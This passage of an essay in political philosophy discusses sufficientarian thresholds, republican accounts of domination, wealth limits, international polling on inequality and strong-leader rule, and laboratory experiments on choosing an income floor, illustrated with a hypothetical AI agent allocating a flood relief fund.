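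Crisp's principle is more flexible. Below the line, he says, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people receive it, and the worse off they are. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) turns part of his view into a formula. For a fixed group of people, a simple version chooses the option with the highest value of Σ [*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*t*)], counting only people below the line. The function *g* rises more and more slowly, so each extra day's food counts for less than the one before. If *g* is the square root, raising a household from 2 days to 4 adds about 0.59 and raising one from 6 to 9 adds about 0.55, so the poorer household gets the truck. But two households going from 6 to 9 would add about 1.10 and outweigh the poorer one, which no number of them could do under the rule about the largest shortfall.

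Bossert and colleagues consider how people fare above the line only to break ties. An agent that was neutral above the line would leave those ties for the city to decide. Ties are common when there is plenty of money, because every plan that brings everyone up to the line has a shortfall of zero. This would happen if the city had 6 million dollars and needed only 2 million to bring everyone up to the line. When the fund is too small to do that, exact ties are rare, and the rule for people below the line settles almost every choice.

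### What the rules have in common

Timmer identifies three claims that all sufficientarian views share: there are at least two ranges, such as "not enough" and "enough", on a single scale of the same good; benefits in some ranges have priority over benefits in others; and lower ranges have greater priority. Timmer leaves open what the good is, how strong the priority should be, and how to distribute benefits within each range. Counting heads, total shortfall and Crisp's principle all fit this description, as do theories that combine a minimum with equality above it. The three claims are therefore a useful statement of what egalitarians and free-market liberals might have in common.

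Timmer also requires the priority to be non-instrumental, meaning that the line matters in itself and not only as a means to something else. A shared floor need not meet this requirement. Knight gives the example of people who need 100 pills to escape severe pain and could use any further pills only as decoration. Utilitarians and egalitarians would both care about the hundredth pill, for their own reasons. *Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs* (2020) uses a similar argument to recommend a sufficiency standard for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and has a limited mandate. Whichever theory of distribution people hold, they have at least one instrumental reason to value thresholds. An AI agent that serves people with different theories is in much the same position as the IMF. But people who agree on the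 line for different reasons may disagree about how much to give up for it.

### Helping the people nearest the line

Counting how many people have enough can favor people just below the line over people far below it. Alcantud and colleagues give an example in which well-being runs from 0 to 1 and the line is 1/2. Two people have 3/8 and 1/4. Transferring all of the second person's well-being to the first leaves them with 5/8 and 0. By that count, this is an improvement, because one of them now has enough. Minimizing weighted shortfall avoids this result.

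Counting the people below the minimum is still the right rule for goods that work only when they are complete. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* gives the example of a sick patient whom half a pill does not cure, so how far someone falls short of the full dose makes no difference. An agent could sensibly use this rule for courses of antibiotics and weighted shortfall for food. The objection applies equally when the minimum is only part of justice, but it is an objection to one particular rule, and the agent can choose another.

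### How strong the priority should be

Crisp argues for absolute priority with a case about chocolates. Ten people at welfare level 1 could each rise to 51 through pain relief, or 15,000 people at level 98 could each rise to 99 by receiving a really good chocolate. He weights each one-level gain, from 100 for the step from 1 to 2 down to 3 for the step from 98 to 99. The pain relief is then worth 37,750, less than the 45,000 for the chocolates. Smaller weights at the top would not solve the problem, because enough chocolates could always make up the difference. Crisp concludes that gains above the line should never outweigh nontrivial gains below it.

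Knight thinks this goes too far. He sets the line at 100 and compares a world in which two people have 200 and 99 with one in which both have 100. Absolute priority favors the equal world, so one person loses 100 units to give the other 1. The answer would be the same if the loss fell on ten people, or on billions. Crisp could call a single unit trivial, but Knight replies that some slightly larger benefit would then count as nontrivial, and its weight would jump from almost nothing to more than any gain above the line. Knight also argues from ordinary practice that a new airport terminal that shortens queues for ten million passengers a year may be worth building, even if a handful of construction workers will probably suffer serious injuries.

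His alternative is to count each unit below the line *w* times as much as a unit above it. In the food example, 5 days' food for the household with 2 is then worth 5*w* and 12 days' food for the household with 20 is worth 12, so the hungrier household comes first if *w* is more than 2.4. In Knight's example, *w* has to exceed 100 before one person should lose 100 units so that another can gain 1. He shows that the sacrifice still comes out ahead at a weight of 101, by 20,200 to 20,199. Any weight from 3 to 99 gives answers that many people would consider sensible in both cases, so the cases don't help choose a weight within that range. Knight admits that any choice of weight needs a justification.

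This difficulty is more serious for a shared floor than for a complete theory of justice. To apply a weight, the agent has to judge how much gains above the line are worth, which comes close to the kind of judgment it is supposed to leave to others. Absolute priority avoids that judgment but may produce results that few residents would accept. In Knight's example, three people can have either 200, 200 and 99, or 300, 100 and 100. Absolute priority favors the second distribution because the worst-off person gets one more unit. An agent that chose it would make the group much more unequal while claiming to have no view about inequality. Adding a principle of equality for people above the line would not help, because the agent would apply it only after doing everything possible for the person below.

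It is probably best to set the line low and leave the worst trade-offs to the city. Giving absolute priority to people below the line is far easier to accept when they are hungry than when they are just short of a good life. If bringing one more household up to the line would use most of the fund, the agent should report the cost and ask the city what to do, while continuing to feed everyone it can.

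### Who draws the line

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that agency and similar goods come in degrees, and that no single level is special. Paula Casal adds that it is strange for people to go from absolute priority to none the moment they have enough. Timmer replies that Rawls's theory has similar drops, since people lose their priority once their basic liberties are secure, while others still lack those liberties. *Sufficiency or Priority?* suggests that priority could instead shrink steadily to zero as people approach the line. That removes the sudden drop, but someone still has to decide where the line is and how fast priority shrinks.

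Timmer points out that a distinction can have a gray area and still be real, just as day differs from night though no exact moment separates them. He also gives up looking for a natural line that researchers could discover. On his political version of the view, people need a threshold to say what they owe one another, and a fair democratic procedure can set it, provided that people can challenge the result. When it is unclear whether someone has enough, officials can treat them as if they do not.

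Basili and colleagues find the literature "almost silent" on how to select the threshold. They prove that some procedures, including simple majority voting among an odd number of people, respect unanimous opinions and give voters no reason to misstate their views. The proof assumes that voters like an option less the further it is from their favorite. For example, if five council members want 5, 7, 10, 14 and 30 days of food, 10 days beats every alternative in a majority vote, and the member who wants 30 gains nothing by asking for 60.

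Setting the minimum by vote takes the decision away from the developer, which suits an AI system that serves people who disagree. A vote does not answer Arneson's objection, which is harder to dismiss when the floor is only part of justice. A full theory of justice can be vague about the line because it also covers people just above it. If the minimum is 10 days' food, an agent that acts below the line and takes no side above it will feed a household with 9 days' food and may do nothing for one with 10. A majority could also vote for a 2-day minimum, so medical evidence about what keeps people healthy should limit the choices.

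### Inequality above the line

In Casal's best-known objection, a hospital already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. A donor then provides spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best in world cinema, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair even though everyone has enough.

Some sufficientarians accept the consequence. Frankfurt wrote that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. Crisp imagines fine wine going either to ten rich people or to 10,000 even richer ones, and sees no reason to give the ten priority. Knight responds with a case in which only two people are alive. One has 1,000 units and the other has 999, because someone now dead discriminated against her for her race. If one more unit is available, it seems right to give it to her.

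Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, takes a more moderate position, arguing that the reasons for helping people further change once they have enough. This is compatible with thinking that inequality above the line can still be unjust. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, uses Shields's later work to distinguish indifference, the belief that inequalities above the line are not unjust, from agnosticism, which means not knowing or withholding judgment. The agent in the flooded city would be agnostic, so it could secure the minimum without telling Casal that the hospital's decision was fair. Her objection therefore has much less force against a floor presented as only the agreed part of justice.

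Vandamme gives practical reasons for concentrating on the minimum, such as its urgency and the greater chance that other citizens will accept it. He also warns that well-off people, including most professional philosophers, should distrust a principle that leaves their own advantages alone. He notes that rich societies provide many services above any likely minimum, so they must still decide how to share them. The hospital's administrators, for example, have to allocate the visitors' rooms and the good meals. An agent could lay out ways of sharing them and ask the administrators to choose, but if they chose their favorites again, the other patients could not object on the basis of a guarantee of food and medicine.

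## Defining extreme domination

A patient in Casal's hospital could have all the medicine she needs and still be in a bad position if the administrators could stop her treatment whenever they liked. A social minimum would not help her, because she already has enough. A limit on domination addresses her actual problem, which is that she depends on people whom nobody can overrule.

### The kind master

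The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern account of this kind of power, reviving a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. He told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought having a "boss", or *dominus*, made a person unfree. He defines people as free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". By "arbitrary" he means uncontrolled, not unpredictable.

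The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates domination with the example of a kind slave owner. The law lets him whip his slaves for no reason, but he mostly leaves them alone. Republicans consider his slaves unfree because he can change his mind at any time. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, they would be fairly free, and freer than a cruel owner's slaves. A slave who learned to read his owner's moods and please him would grow freer every year. Republicans find these conclusions absurd. The same reasoning applies to a colony that an empire hardly governs. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the power that let the English make American colonists pay one penny would also let them take the colonists' last penny.

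A powerful person therefore cannot end domination by deciding to behave well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks that only external checks reduce it. In the flooded city, an official who can cut off payments with no appeal dominates the families on his list, even if he promises to be fair and never cuts anyone off. They still have reason to flatter him and keep quiet about his mistakes. An appeals board with the power to restore their payments would change that.

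Philosophers disagree about what counts as a check on power. Frank Lovett argued that publicly known rules are enough if something reliably enforces them. He accepted that even apartheid might then not be domination if officials kept strictly to its written rules, though it would still be oppressive. Pettit thinks that the people subject to a power must control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob does not dominate her when he refuses to return it early, because he is following her instructions. But hardly any citizen has that much control over a government. A workable limit on domination probably needs to draw on both accounts, with independent judges to enforce the rules and some way for the people living under those rules to change them or remove whoever is in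 charge.

### Whether unused power counts

Pettit's definition seems to count too many people as dominating others. A strong man could beat up most of his neighbors, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would avoid this by counting only actual or attempted interference as domination. Ian Shapiro gives an example that supports her. A playground bully could hurt any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he attacks only the black children. It sounds wrong to say he dominates the white children just as much.

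Defenders of Pettit's view can answer that the strong man and the nurse are checked if they would go to prison for using their power. They also have a good objection to Friedman's alternative. A wife who escapes her husband's violence by flattering him and keeping out of his way suffers no interference, so on that view he does not dominate her. Yet her constant caution seems to be a sign of domination.

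The dispute matters less for an AI agent than for philosophers. Suppose the mayor asks the agent to build the payment system with a hidden switch that can stop any household's money. On Friedman's view, nobody dominates anyone until the mayor uses the switch. But people who care only about actual interference should also want it removed. If there were a 5 percent chance each month that the mayor or a successor would use it against a particular family, the chance over a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Some critics of republican freedom, beginning perhaps with William Paley in 1785, have said that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. They would have nearly as much reason as Pettit to object to the switch. They would disagree with him only if the person holding it were certain never to use it, and an agent cannot identify such a person.

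### Equality as a relation between people

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argues that many egalitarian philosophers had neglected power. They thought the purpose of equality was to compensate people for bad luck, such as being born with few talents. Anderson thinks its purpose is to end oppression and create a community whose members treat one another as equals. She points out that egalitarian movements fought hierarchies of race, sex, caste and class in which people of higher rank could exclude others, hurt them or force them to obey. These hierarchies largely caused the unequal distribution of goods.

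Money still matters on this view, because people who cannot support themselves are at the mercy of whoever will support them. Anderson argues, for example, that someone who stays at home to look after children should have enough of their partner's income to be safe from domination. One purpose of a social minimum is therefore to protect people from domination, which gives those who care more about freedom than about need a reason to accept it. She adds that nobody should have to grovel for their share. If the flood victims had to praise the mayor on camera to collect their food, they would receive the minimum without being treated as equals.

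Anderson also denies that consent always makes a relationship acceptable. She holds that a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery is void, because a person cannot release others from their duty to respect her dignity. Nozick disagreed, and thought that a free system would allow people to make such contracts.

Anderson writes that once everyone has the freedoms they need to function as an equal, further inequalities of income "do not seem so troubling in themselves", and that they may be larger where money is harder to turn into status or political influence. She finds the difference principle too demanding because it could require considerable sacrifices from people just above the bottom for very small gains to those at the bottom. Her position on income is close to a distributive floor, but her theory also calls for careers open to talent, an end to discrimination in shops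 and schools, and perhaps new norms about who does the housework, so a limit on domination that conservatives and libertarians might share has to be narrower.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

Slavery and tyranny are such clear cases of domination that some theorists would reject any definition that excluded them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights condemns both. Article 4 prohibits slavery and servitude, Article 8 establishes a right to a remedy in national courts for violations of fundamental rights, and Article 21 bases the authority of government on the will of the people, expressed in genuine elections.

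Domination is extreme when people cannot escape it and have no remedy against someone who controls their liberty, safety or means of staying alive. Debt bondage begins with a loan but can end up much like slavery. Suppose a brickmaker owes his employer 500 dollars and earns 60 dollars a month. The employer charges him 55 dollars a month for food and a bed, adds 10 dollars in interest and forbids him to leave until he has paid. His debt grows by 5 dollars every month, so he can never pay it off and leave. Someone who seizes a state can put millions of people in a similar position. If a general closes the courts and cancels elections, nobody can overrule him, and most of the population cannot leave.

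Ordinary employment is harder to classify. In the nineteenth century, American labor republicans argued that workers were unfree because they had to work for the owners of land and tools to make a living. A writer in their *Journal of United Labor* complained that a worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Others reply that a worker can quit. Much depends on what the worker would lose by quitting, which Lovett also treated as important in his early work. An engineer with three job offers has little to fear from her manager, but a farmworker whose visa, housing and wages all depend on one employer may have a great deal to fear. An AI agent should therefore not treat wage labor in general as domination, but it should refuse to help an employer confiscate workers' passports.

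Whether markets can dominate people is also disputed. On one reading of Karl Marx, market forces dominate producers, who must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. Pettit and Lovett reply that only agents, meaning people or organized groups, can dominate. A company with most of the sales in its market is an agent, but customers can often do without its product, and courts and regulators can restrain it. Its power amounts to extreme domination only if it resembles that of the man who owns the only water hole in Nozick's desert.

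Software can hold a similar position. In some warehouses, programs assign work and dismiss workers who fall behind or cut their hours, and the workers typically cannot contest these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible case of domination without a human master. An agent dividing the flood fund could have the same sort of power over 2,000 households, even if its decisions were fair. The limit on domination must therefore apply to the agent too, and a family should be able to appeal to a person with the authority to overrule it.

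For cases between slavery and an ordinary job, it helps to ask whether someone gained power by a fair process, whether anyone can check or remove that power, and whether its holder uses it openly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude directs the model to similar questions. Suppose the mayor wants sole control of the flood fund. If the elected council grants it for sixty days, an auditor reviews the payments and the public can read the accounts, there is little to worry about. There would be much more to worry about if he used the flood as an excuse to postpone an election, dismissed the auditor and told the agent to keep the accounts secret.

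These questions can give conflicting answers. A slave owner in Virginia in 1850 had bought people openly and legally. An elected president who shuts down the supreme court also came to power fairly. In both cases the decisive fact is that nobody can stop them, so the question about checks should count most. Secrecy is weaker evidence, because an honest official may need to hide the address of a woman whose husband is looking for her. Fair process is the most controversial test for property. Nozick would say that a man who inherits a billion dollars came by it fairly, and many egalitarians would disagree.

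### An upper limit on wealth

Large fortunes are the most important disputed case, since they involve both power and distribution. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. In *Having Too Much* (2023), she sets the limit at the point where more money no longer helps a person flourish, and calls anything beyond it surplus money. One of her arguments is that this money should go to urgent needs, such as relieving extreme poverty and dealing with climate change, because any good it does its owners should not count in public decisions.

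Her other argument is about democracy. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, she describes four ways to turn money into political power. Rich people can give to politicians who will later feel obliged to them. They can influence who gets on the ballot, since candidates need donors to run. They can shape opinion by buying newspapers or paying for lobbyists and think tanks. And if their wealth is in companies, they can threaten to move production abroad when voters choose a policy they dislike. Poorer citizens who spend money on politics have to give up something they need, but people with surplus money do not.

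This argument is relevant to the floor because a fortune large enough to control elections and courts would give its owner unchecked power. Hayek's followers and socialists could both object to that. But it does not follow that the state should limit fortunes. In *Why Limitarianism?* (2023), Robeyns says that the democratic argument assumes that institutions cannot keep money out of politics. Her critics can propose stronger protections, such as rules on campaign donations and public broadcasting. Dean Machin has suggested making the superrich choose between a 100 percent tax on wealth above a set level and the loss of some political rights. Robeyns replies that no law will stop rich people from funding research that suits them or from socializing with ministers they met at school. She is probably right that some influence will always remain. How much, and whether it would amount to domination,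 are empirical questions on which reasonable people differ.

People who accept Robeyns's argument may still disagree about the limit. Robert Huseby objects that the gap between rich and poor threatens political equality, not surplus money itself. Robeyns concedes that large gaps are the problem and that the democratic argument might require a different limit, perhaps one that depends on what other people have, but she maintains that a cap would still narrow the gap. A libertarian could add that officials with the authority to confiscate all wealth above a limit would themselves have dangerous power.

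A cap on wealth is also a rule about distribution above the minimum, where the agent is supposed to take no side. It should refuse to help a billionaire bribe a judge, and it should explain the arguments for and against a wealth cap without recommending one. The drawback is that if Robeyns is right that no barrier can keep wealth from becoming political power, leaving the cap to voters leaves a source of domination in place, and their decision may already reflect the influence she worries about.

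### Worry about the political influence of the rich

Public opinion gives her argument some support. *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* (Wike, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, in 36 countries, half high-income and half middle-income. Between January and May 2024, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 41,503 adults outside the United States and 3,600 within it, by phone, in person or through online panels.

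In the median country, 54 percent of people called the gap between rich and poor a very big problem. A median of 60 percent thought that rich people's excessive political influence contributed a great deal to inequality, and another 26 percent said a fair amount. Pew asked about five other causes, including poor education and some people working harder than others, but political influence came first in 31 of the 36 countries. Concern was lower in some countries, such as Sweden, where only 25 percent said that influence contributed a great deal.

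People on the left were often more worried than people on the right, as these four countries show.

| Country | Gap is a very big problem: left | Gap is a very big problem: right | Influence contributes a great deal: left | Influence contributes a great deal: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76% | 30% | 80% | 48% |
| Australia | 61% | 21% | 75% | 33% |
| South Korea | 66% | 31% | 42% | 27% |
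| United Kingdom | 72% | 45% | 80% | 54% |

Pew asked about ideology in 29 countries and found significant differences between left and right on the gap between rich and poor in 15 of them, but on the political influence of the rich in only 10. At least 18 percent of American conservatives must have blamed the influence of the rich without considering the gap itself a very big problem. This fits the idea that people can object to power while disagreeing about equality, although in Australia left and right were as far apart on influence as they were on the gap.

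The Pew result is not evidence that people agree on a rule, because Pew asked what causes inequality, not what anyone should do about it. A socialist who wants to cap wealth could answer "a great deal", and so could a liberal who wants limits on donations or a libertarian who thinks a smaller government would have fewer favors to sell. Majorities in 33 of the countries also wanted major changes to the economic system or complete reform, but the question did not specify which changes.

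### Support for unchecked rule

Polling provides more direct evidence against a consensus on political domination. In spring 2023, Pew asked people in 24 countries whether rule by a strong leader whom neither parliament nor the courts can stop would be a good way to govern. A median of 26 percent said it would, and 15 percent said the same of military rule, according to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024). Majorities in 19 countries rejected rule by such a leader, but two-thirds of Indians and about half of Indonesians approved. Since 2017, approval had risen in eight of the 22 countries with earlier figures and fallen in four.

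Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) combines the two questions. The share of people who approved of a strong leader, military rule or both ranged from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. Yet majorities in every country also approved of rule by elected representatives, so more than a third of Indians must have approved of both kinds of system. When Pew asked how to improve democracy, few people anywhere proposed abolishing it. Many supporters of a strong leader may be imagining a popular politician who gets past obstructive judges, not a dictator. But they would still be relying on the leader's character instead of the courts to protect them, like people who depend on a kind master.

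People seem to value elections more than other checks. Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust commissions* (2026) reports that across 38 African countries, an average of 74 percent support electing leaders and 79 percent reject dictatorship, although support for elections has weakened over the past decade. Opposition to military rule is less dependable. Fewer than half of South African citizens oppose it, according to Afrobarometer's *Democracy On Shaky Ground in South Africa*. *Elections Without Constraints?* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026) found that people in many countries consistently prioritize free and fair elections but care less about limits on the executive, especially when the alternative comes with a promise of prosperity.

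That finding complicates a floor that combines a guaranteed minimum with protection against domination, because a leader could offer people the minimum in exchange for giving up the protection. Poorer people may be the most open to such an offer. In Britain, 47 percent of people with below-median incomes supported a strong leader or military rule, compared with 27 percent of people with higher incomes. One supporter, a 31-year-old woman, told Pew that politicians should listen to the poorer classes and do more for homeless people.

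Support for checks can also depend on who is in power. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) reports on American surveys about leaders who bend the rules to get things done. Support for such leaders was fairly low in both parties in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but had risen among Republicans by the next survey, under Donald Trump. Rawls's test for a truce was whether a group would keep to an agreement after it became dominant, and some of these voters appear not to have done so.

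Gabriel expected rights against harm to command wider support than rights to goods. That may be true of slavery and violence, but it is doubtful for rule without courts. A developer who wants an AI agent to refuse to help someone seize a state therefore cannot justify this by popularity alone. A better reason for the refusal is that such a seizure is hard to undo. Voters who regret a high tax can vote to lower it, but they may have no way to take back power over the courts and the elections once they give it to a leader. The leader would also rule people who voted against him and never agreed to trust his character.

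## Testing in experiments whether people choose a minimum

People who answer a survey usually know how much they earn, so a wealthy respondent who opposes a guaranteed minimum may be protecting her income, and a poor one who supports it may expect to collect it. Rawls's veil of ignorance removes this bias by hiding everyone's position, but theorists disagreed about what people would choose behind it. Rawls thought they would choose the difference principle, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize the group's total well-being.

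The political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tried to settle the question by putting real people behind a veil of ignorance. *Choosing Justice* describes 98 sessions with students at four universities in the United States, Canada and Poland. They argue that if laboratory conditions are close enough to impartial, a principle that groups accept unanimously has a claim to be a valid principle of justice, and a principle that attracts hardly any support is presumably not valid.

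### Five students and a bag of slips

In each session, five students first read about four principles for distributing income. The highest-minimum principle, which the experimenters used to represent the difference principle, makes the lowest income as high as possible. The highest-average principle, which they used to represent Harsanyi's view, maximizes only the average income. A floor constraint maximizes the average while keeping every income at or above a set amount. A range limit maximizes the average while keeping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes within a set amount. Anyone who wanted a floor constraint or a range limit had to name the amount.

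After passing a test on the principles, the students in most sessions practiced on four tables of yearly household incomes. This was the first.

| Distribution | Low class | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $23,500 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $27,000 | $28,000 | $29,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 |
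| 4 | $13,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $22,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |

The averages are weighted by the number of people in each of the five income classes. The highest-average principle selects distribution 3, where the poorest households get 6,000 dollars. The highest-minimum principle selects distribution 4, where the poorest get 13,000 but the average is 7,000 lower than in distribution 3. A floor of 10,000 rules out distribution 3, and distribution 2 has the highest average of the rest. A floor of 12,000 also rules out distribution 2, so distribution 1 is selected.

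A range limit does not reliably help the poorest. A limit of 16,000 dollars selects distribution 1. A limit of 25,000 dollars allows all four distributions, so it selects distribution 3, the same as having no limit.

After choosing a principle, each student drew a slip from a bag that assigned her to one of the five classes. She received $1 for every $10,000 the table listed for that class. If she drew the low class, she earned $0.60 under the highest average and $1.30 under the highest minimum. The slip also listed what she would have earned under each of the other principles.

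The group then had to agree on one principle for a further payment with higher stakes. Its members did not know which distributions the experimenters would use or which class they would be assigned to. They could propose their own principles, and they talked for about 25 minutes on average before voting by secret ballot. If they could not agree unanimously, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

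### What the groups chose

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose a floor constraint, 10 the highest average, 7 a range limit and only 1 the highest minimum. Five of these groups decided by majority vote and the other 76 unanimously. Seven more groups failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where discussion was mistakenly ended after five minutes.

The Warsaw sessions are the best check on whether the result depends on a country's politics. Poland was under communist rule, Manitoba had a socialist provincial government and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. Polish students were more likely than North Americans to think that luck determines lifetime income. Yet of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement, 9 chose a floor constraint, 2 chose a range limit and 1 chose the highest average. But all the participants were university students, so we can learn little from the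 experiments about older or poorer people.

Groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The 61 groups that named a figure set floors from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a median of $12,000. Half of these floors were between $10,000 and $13,000, close to the $10,000 that the experimenters treated as the poverty line.

| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
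| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The groups' general support for redistribution, together with their location, explained 57 percent of the variation. None of the students' social or economic characteristics helped explain it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that impartial people can agree to have a floor and then have to bargain over its height, which depends partly on what their society can afford. A medieval village could not have guaranteed everyone the equivalent of 10,000 dollars, but its people might still have wanted a floor. An AI developer could therefore find much more support for a guaranteed minimum than for any particular amount.

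Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the conditions. In some sessions they made the practice incomes more unequal. In others they credited each student with 40 dollars and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it. In one version they removed every mention of justice. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the height of the floor, but some comparisons had only three or four groups on each side and could easily have missed a real difference.

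### Why they chose it

In the recorded discussions, participants made both moral and self-interested arguments. One student wanted to be sure that "everyone at least has the basic things. After that I don't really care." Another said that without a floor there would be more crime, which would raise everyone's insurance and health costs. Others wanted to become rich, but not while knowing that people were going hungry. Many worried that a high floor would discourage work, and some groups distinguished people who could not work from people who would not. One student proposed supporting widows, orphans and people physically or mentally unable to care for themselves, and estimated that they made up 2 percent of the population.

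These reasons would support different minimums outside the laboratory. The student worried about crime accepts a minimum as something like a truce, while the student who wanted to help only 2 percent of people might object to a minimum that also covered the unemployed. Their votes looked the same because the rule applied regardless of who deserved help.

Unanimous votes also hid disagreement about the principle itself. Every member privately ranked the group's choice first in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups. Before students had learned much from the experiment, 57 percent of them ranked the floor constraint first, and 70 percent did after the group decision. Only 6 percent of its supporters abandoned it during the discussion, compared with 38 percent for the highest average and 59 percent for the highest minimum. The discussion persuaded some people, but many others went along with a rule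 they considered second best. Rawls allowed for this kind of political compromise, but it makes the unanimous votes weaker evidence of shared values than they appear.

### Living under the rule

Nozick's followers would expect support for a minimum to fall once productive people saw their earnings go to others. To test this, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had some groups work for their pay. The students had four minutes to correct the spelling mistakes in each of several passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. They earned 75 cents for finding three errors and 7 dollars for finding eight. The experimenters then taxed the higher earners to bring everyone up to the floor, and repeated the task twice. Some groups had chosen their principle beforehand, knowing they would work but not what the task would be. The experimenters imposed a floor of 9,900 dollars a year on ten other groups without discussion.

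Support for the floor constraint hardly changed. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before the work and 66 afterward. On a five-point scale, taxpayers' average satisfaction was 3.98 at the start and 4.00 at the end, while transfer recipients' average rose from 3.57 to 3.71.

People below the floor could have stopped working and taken home the same amount. In the groups that had chosen their principle, they raised their output from 3.66 corrections to 5.42. In the groups with an imposed floor, recipients' output fell from 3.20 to 3.05, a change too small to mean much. Only the groups that chose their principle had held a discussion, so the difference may come from the discussion, the choice or both. The result still gives the flooded city a reason to adopt its minimum publicly before an agent applies it.

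This was a mild version of Rawls's test for a truce, in which the high earners were the side that had gained the advantage. They kept supporting the floor, but they worked for only three short rounds and gave up a few dollars, whereas a surgeon who pays taxes for thirty years has more time to change her mind.

### Whether the menu produced the result

The list of principles made the floor constraint an easy compromise. In the practice tables, the highest average always came with the lowest minimum, the highest minimum came with the lowest average, and the floor constraint was designed to fall in between. A group could also set the floor to suit almost anyone. In the table above, a floor of 6,000 dollars selects the same distribution as the highest-average principle, while a floor of 13,000 selects the same one as the highest-minimum principle. Students who disagreed about justice could vote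 for the same principle and argue only about the size of the floor. The booklet's wording may also have favored the floor constraint, because it accurately but unappealingly described the highest minimum as a principle that "considers only the welfare of the worst-off individual".

Compromise does not fully explain why groups chose a floor, because few chose the range limit, which was just as adjustable and also fell between the extremes. The groups that worked for their pay never saw the practice tables, and 15 of those 18 still chose a floor. Three of them combined it with a range limit, so students did sometimes go beyond the list. One group agreed to divide its earnings equally, reasoning that five people could trust each other to work hard but fifty million could not. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected groups to invent a mixture of a floor and a range limit, so they are unlikely to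 have written the booklet to favor the floor alone. The list probably enlarged the majority for a floor, but it is unlikely to have created that majority.

A more serious problem for the two-part proposal is that a floor constraint is not neutral once everyone has the minimum. It then requires the highest possible average income. In the flooded city, an agent following it would spend the remaining 4 million dollars wherever it added most to total income, perhaps on reopening a factory, even if most residents would rather compensate families for their lost homes. The view of the student who did not care what happened after people had the basics was closer to neutral than the principle most groups chose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did not offer a principle that guaranteed a minimum and left everything else for a later decision, so their result supports the guaranteed minimum but provides little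 evidence about neutrality.

The votes also can't show whether people wanted everyone to reach a particular floor or simply gave extra weight to the poor. Suppose a student scores each distribution by adding its average income to *k* times its lowest income. Distribution 2 scores 23,500 + 10,000*k* and distribution 3 scores 26,000 + 6,000*k*, so she prefers distribution 2 if *k* is greater than 0.625. She prefers it to distribution 4, which scores 19,000 + 13,000*k*, if *k* is less than 1.5. For any *k* between those values, she also prefers distribution 2 to distribution 1. She would therefore choose the same distribution as someone who wanted a floor of 10,000 dollars, even though she has no floor in mind. The two would disagree once everyone in the city had enough, because she would still want to favor the poorest.

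### People who weigh several principles

Researchers can ask people to rate whole income distributions instead of choosing from a list of principles. In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) had 667 undergraduates at two universities in Houston advise an imaginary society to which they did not belong. Each student rated nine income distributions on a scale from 0 to 10. Average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between 2 and 9 times as much as the poorest fifth. The experimenters told students that effort and ability explained 10, 50 or 90 percent of people's incomes, and set the poverty line at $10,000 or $15,000.

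Like participants in the same researchers' 2001 study, most students balanced several considerations. They wanted both equality and a higher average, and would often give up some of one for more of the other. White students tolerated more inequality when they believed that people had earned their incomes. Minority students did not, perhaps because they were more skeptical that effort and ability determine income. Women were more egalitarian than men on average.

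Michelbach and colleagues could match 76 percent of the students to one of six patterns of judgment. Of those, 18 percent consistently gave priority to the worst-off as Rawls recommended, which is about one in seven of all the students. That is far more support than in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, where one group in 81 chose the highest minimum. But individuals giving ratings do not have to persuade four other people, and 10 percent of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students ranked the highest minimum first at the start.

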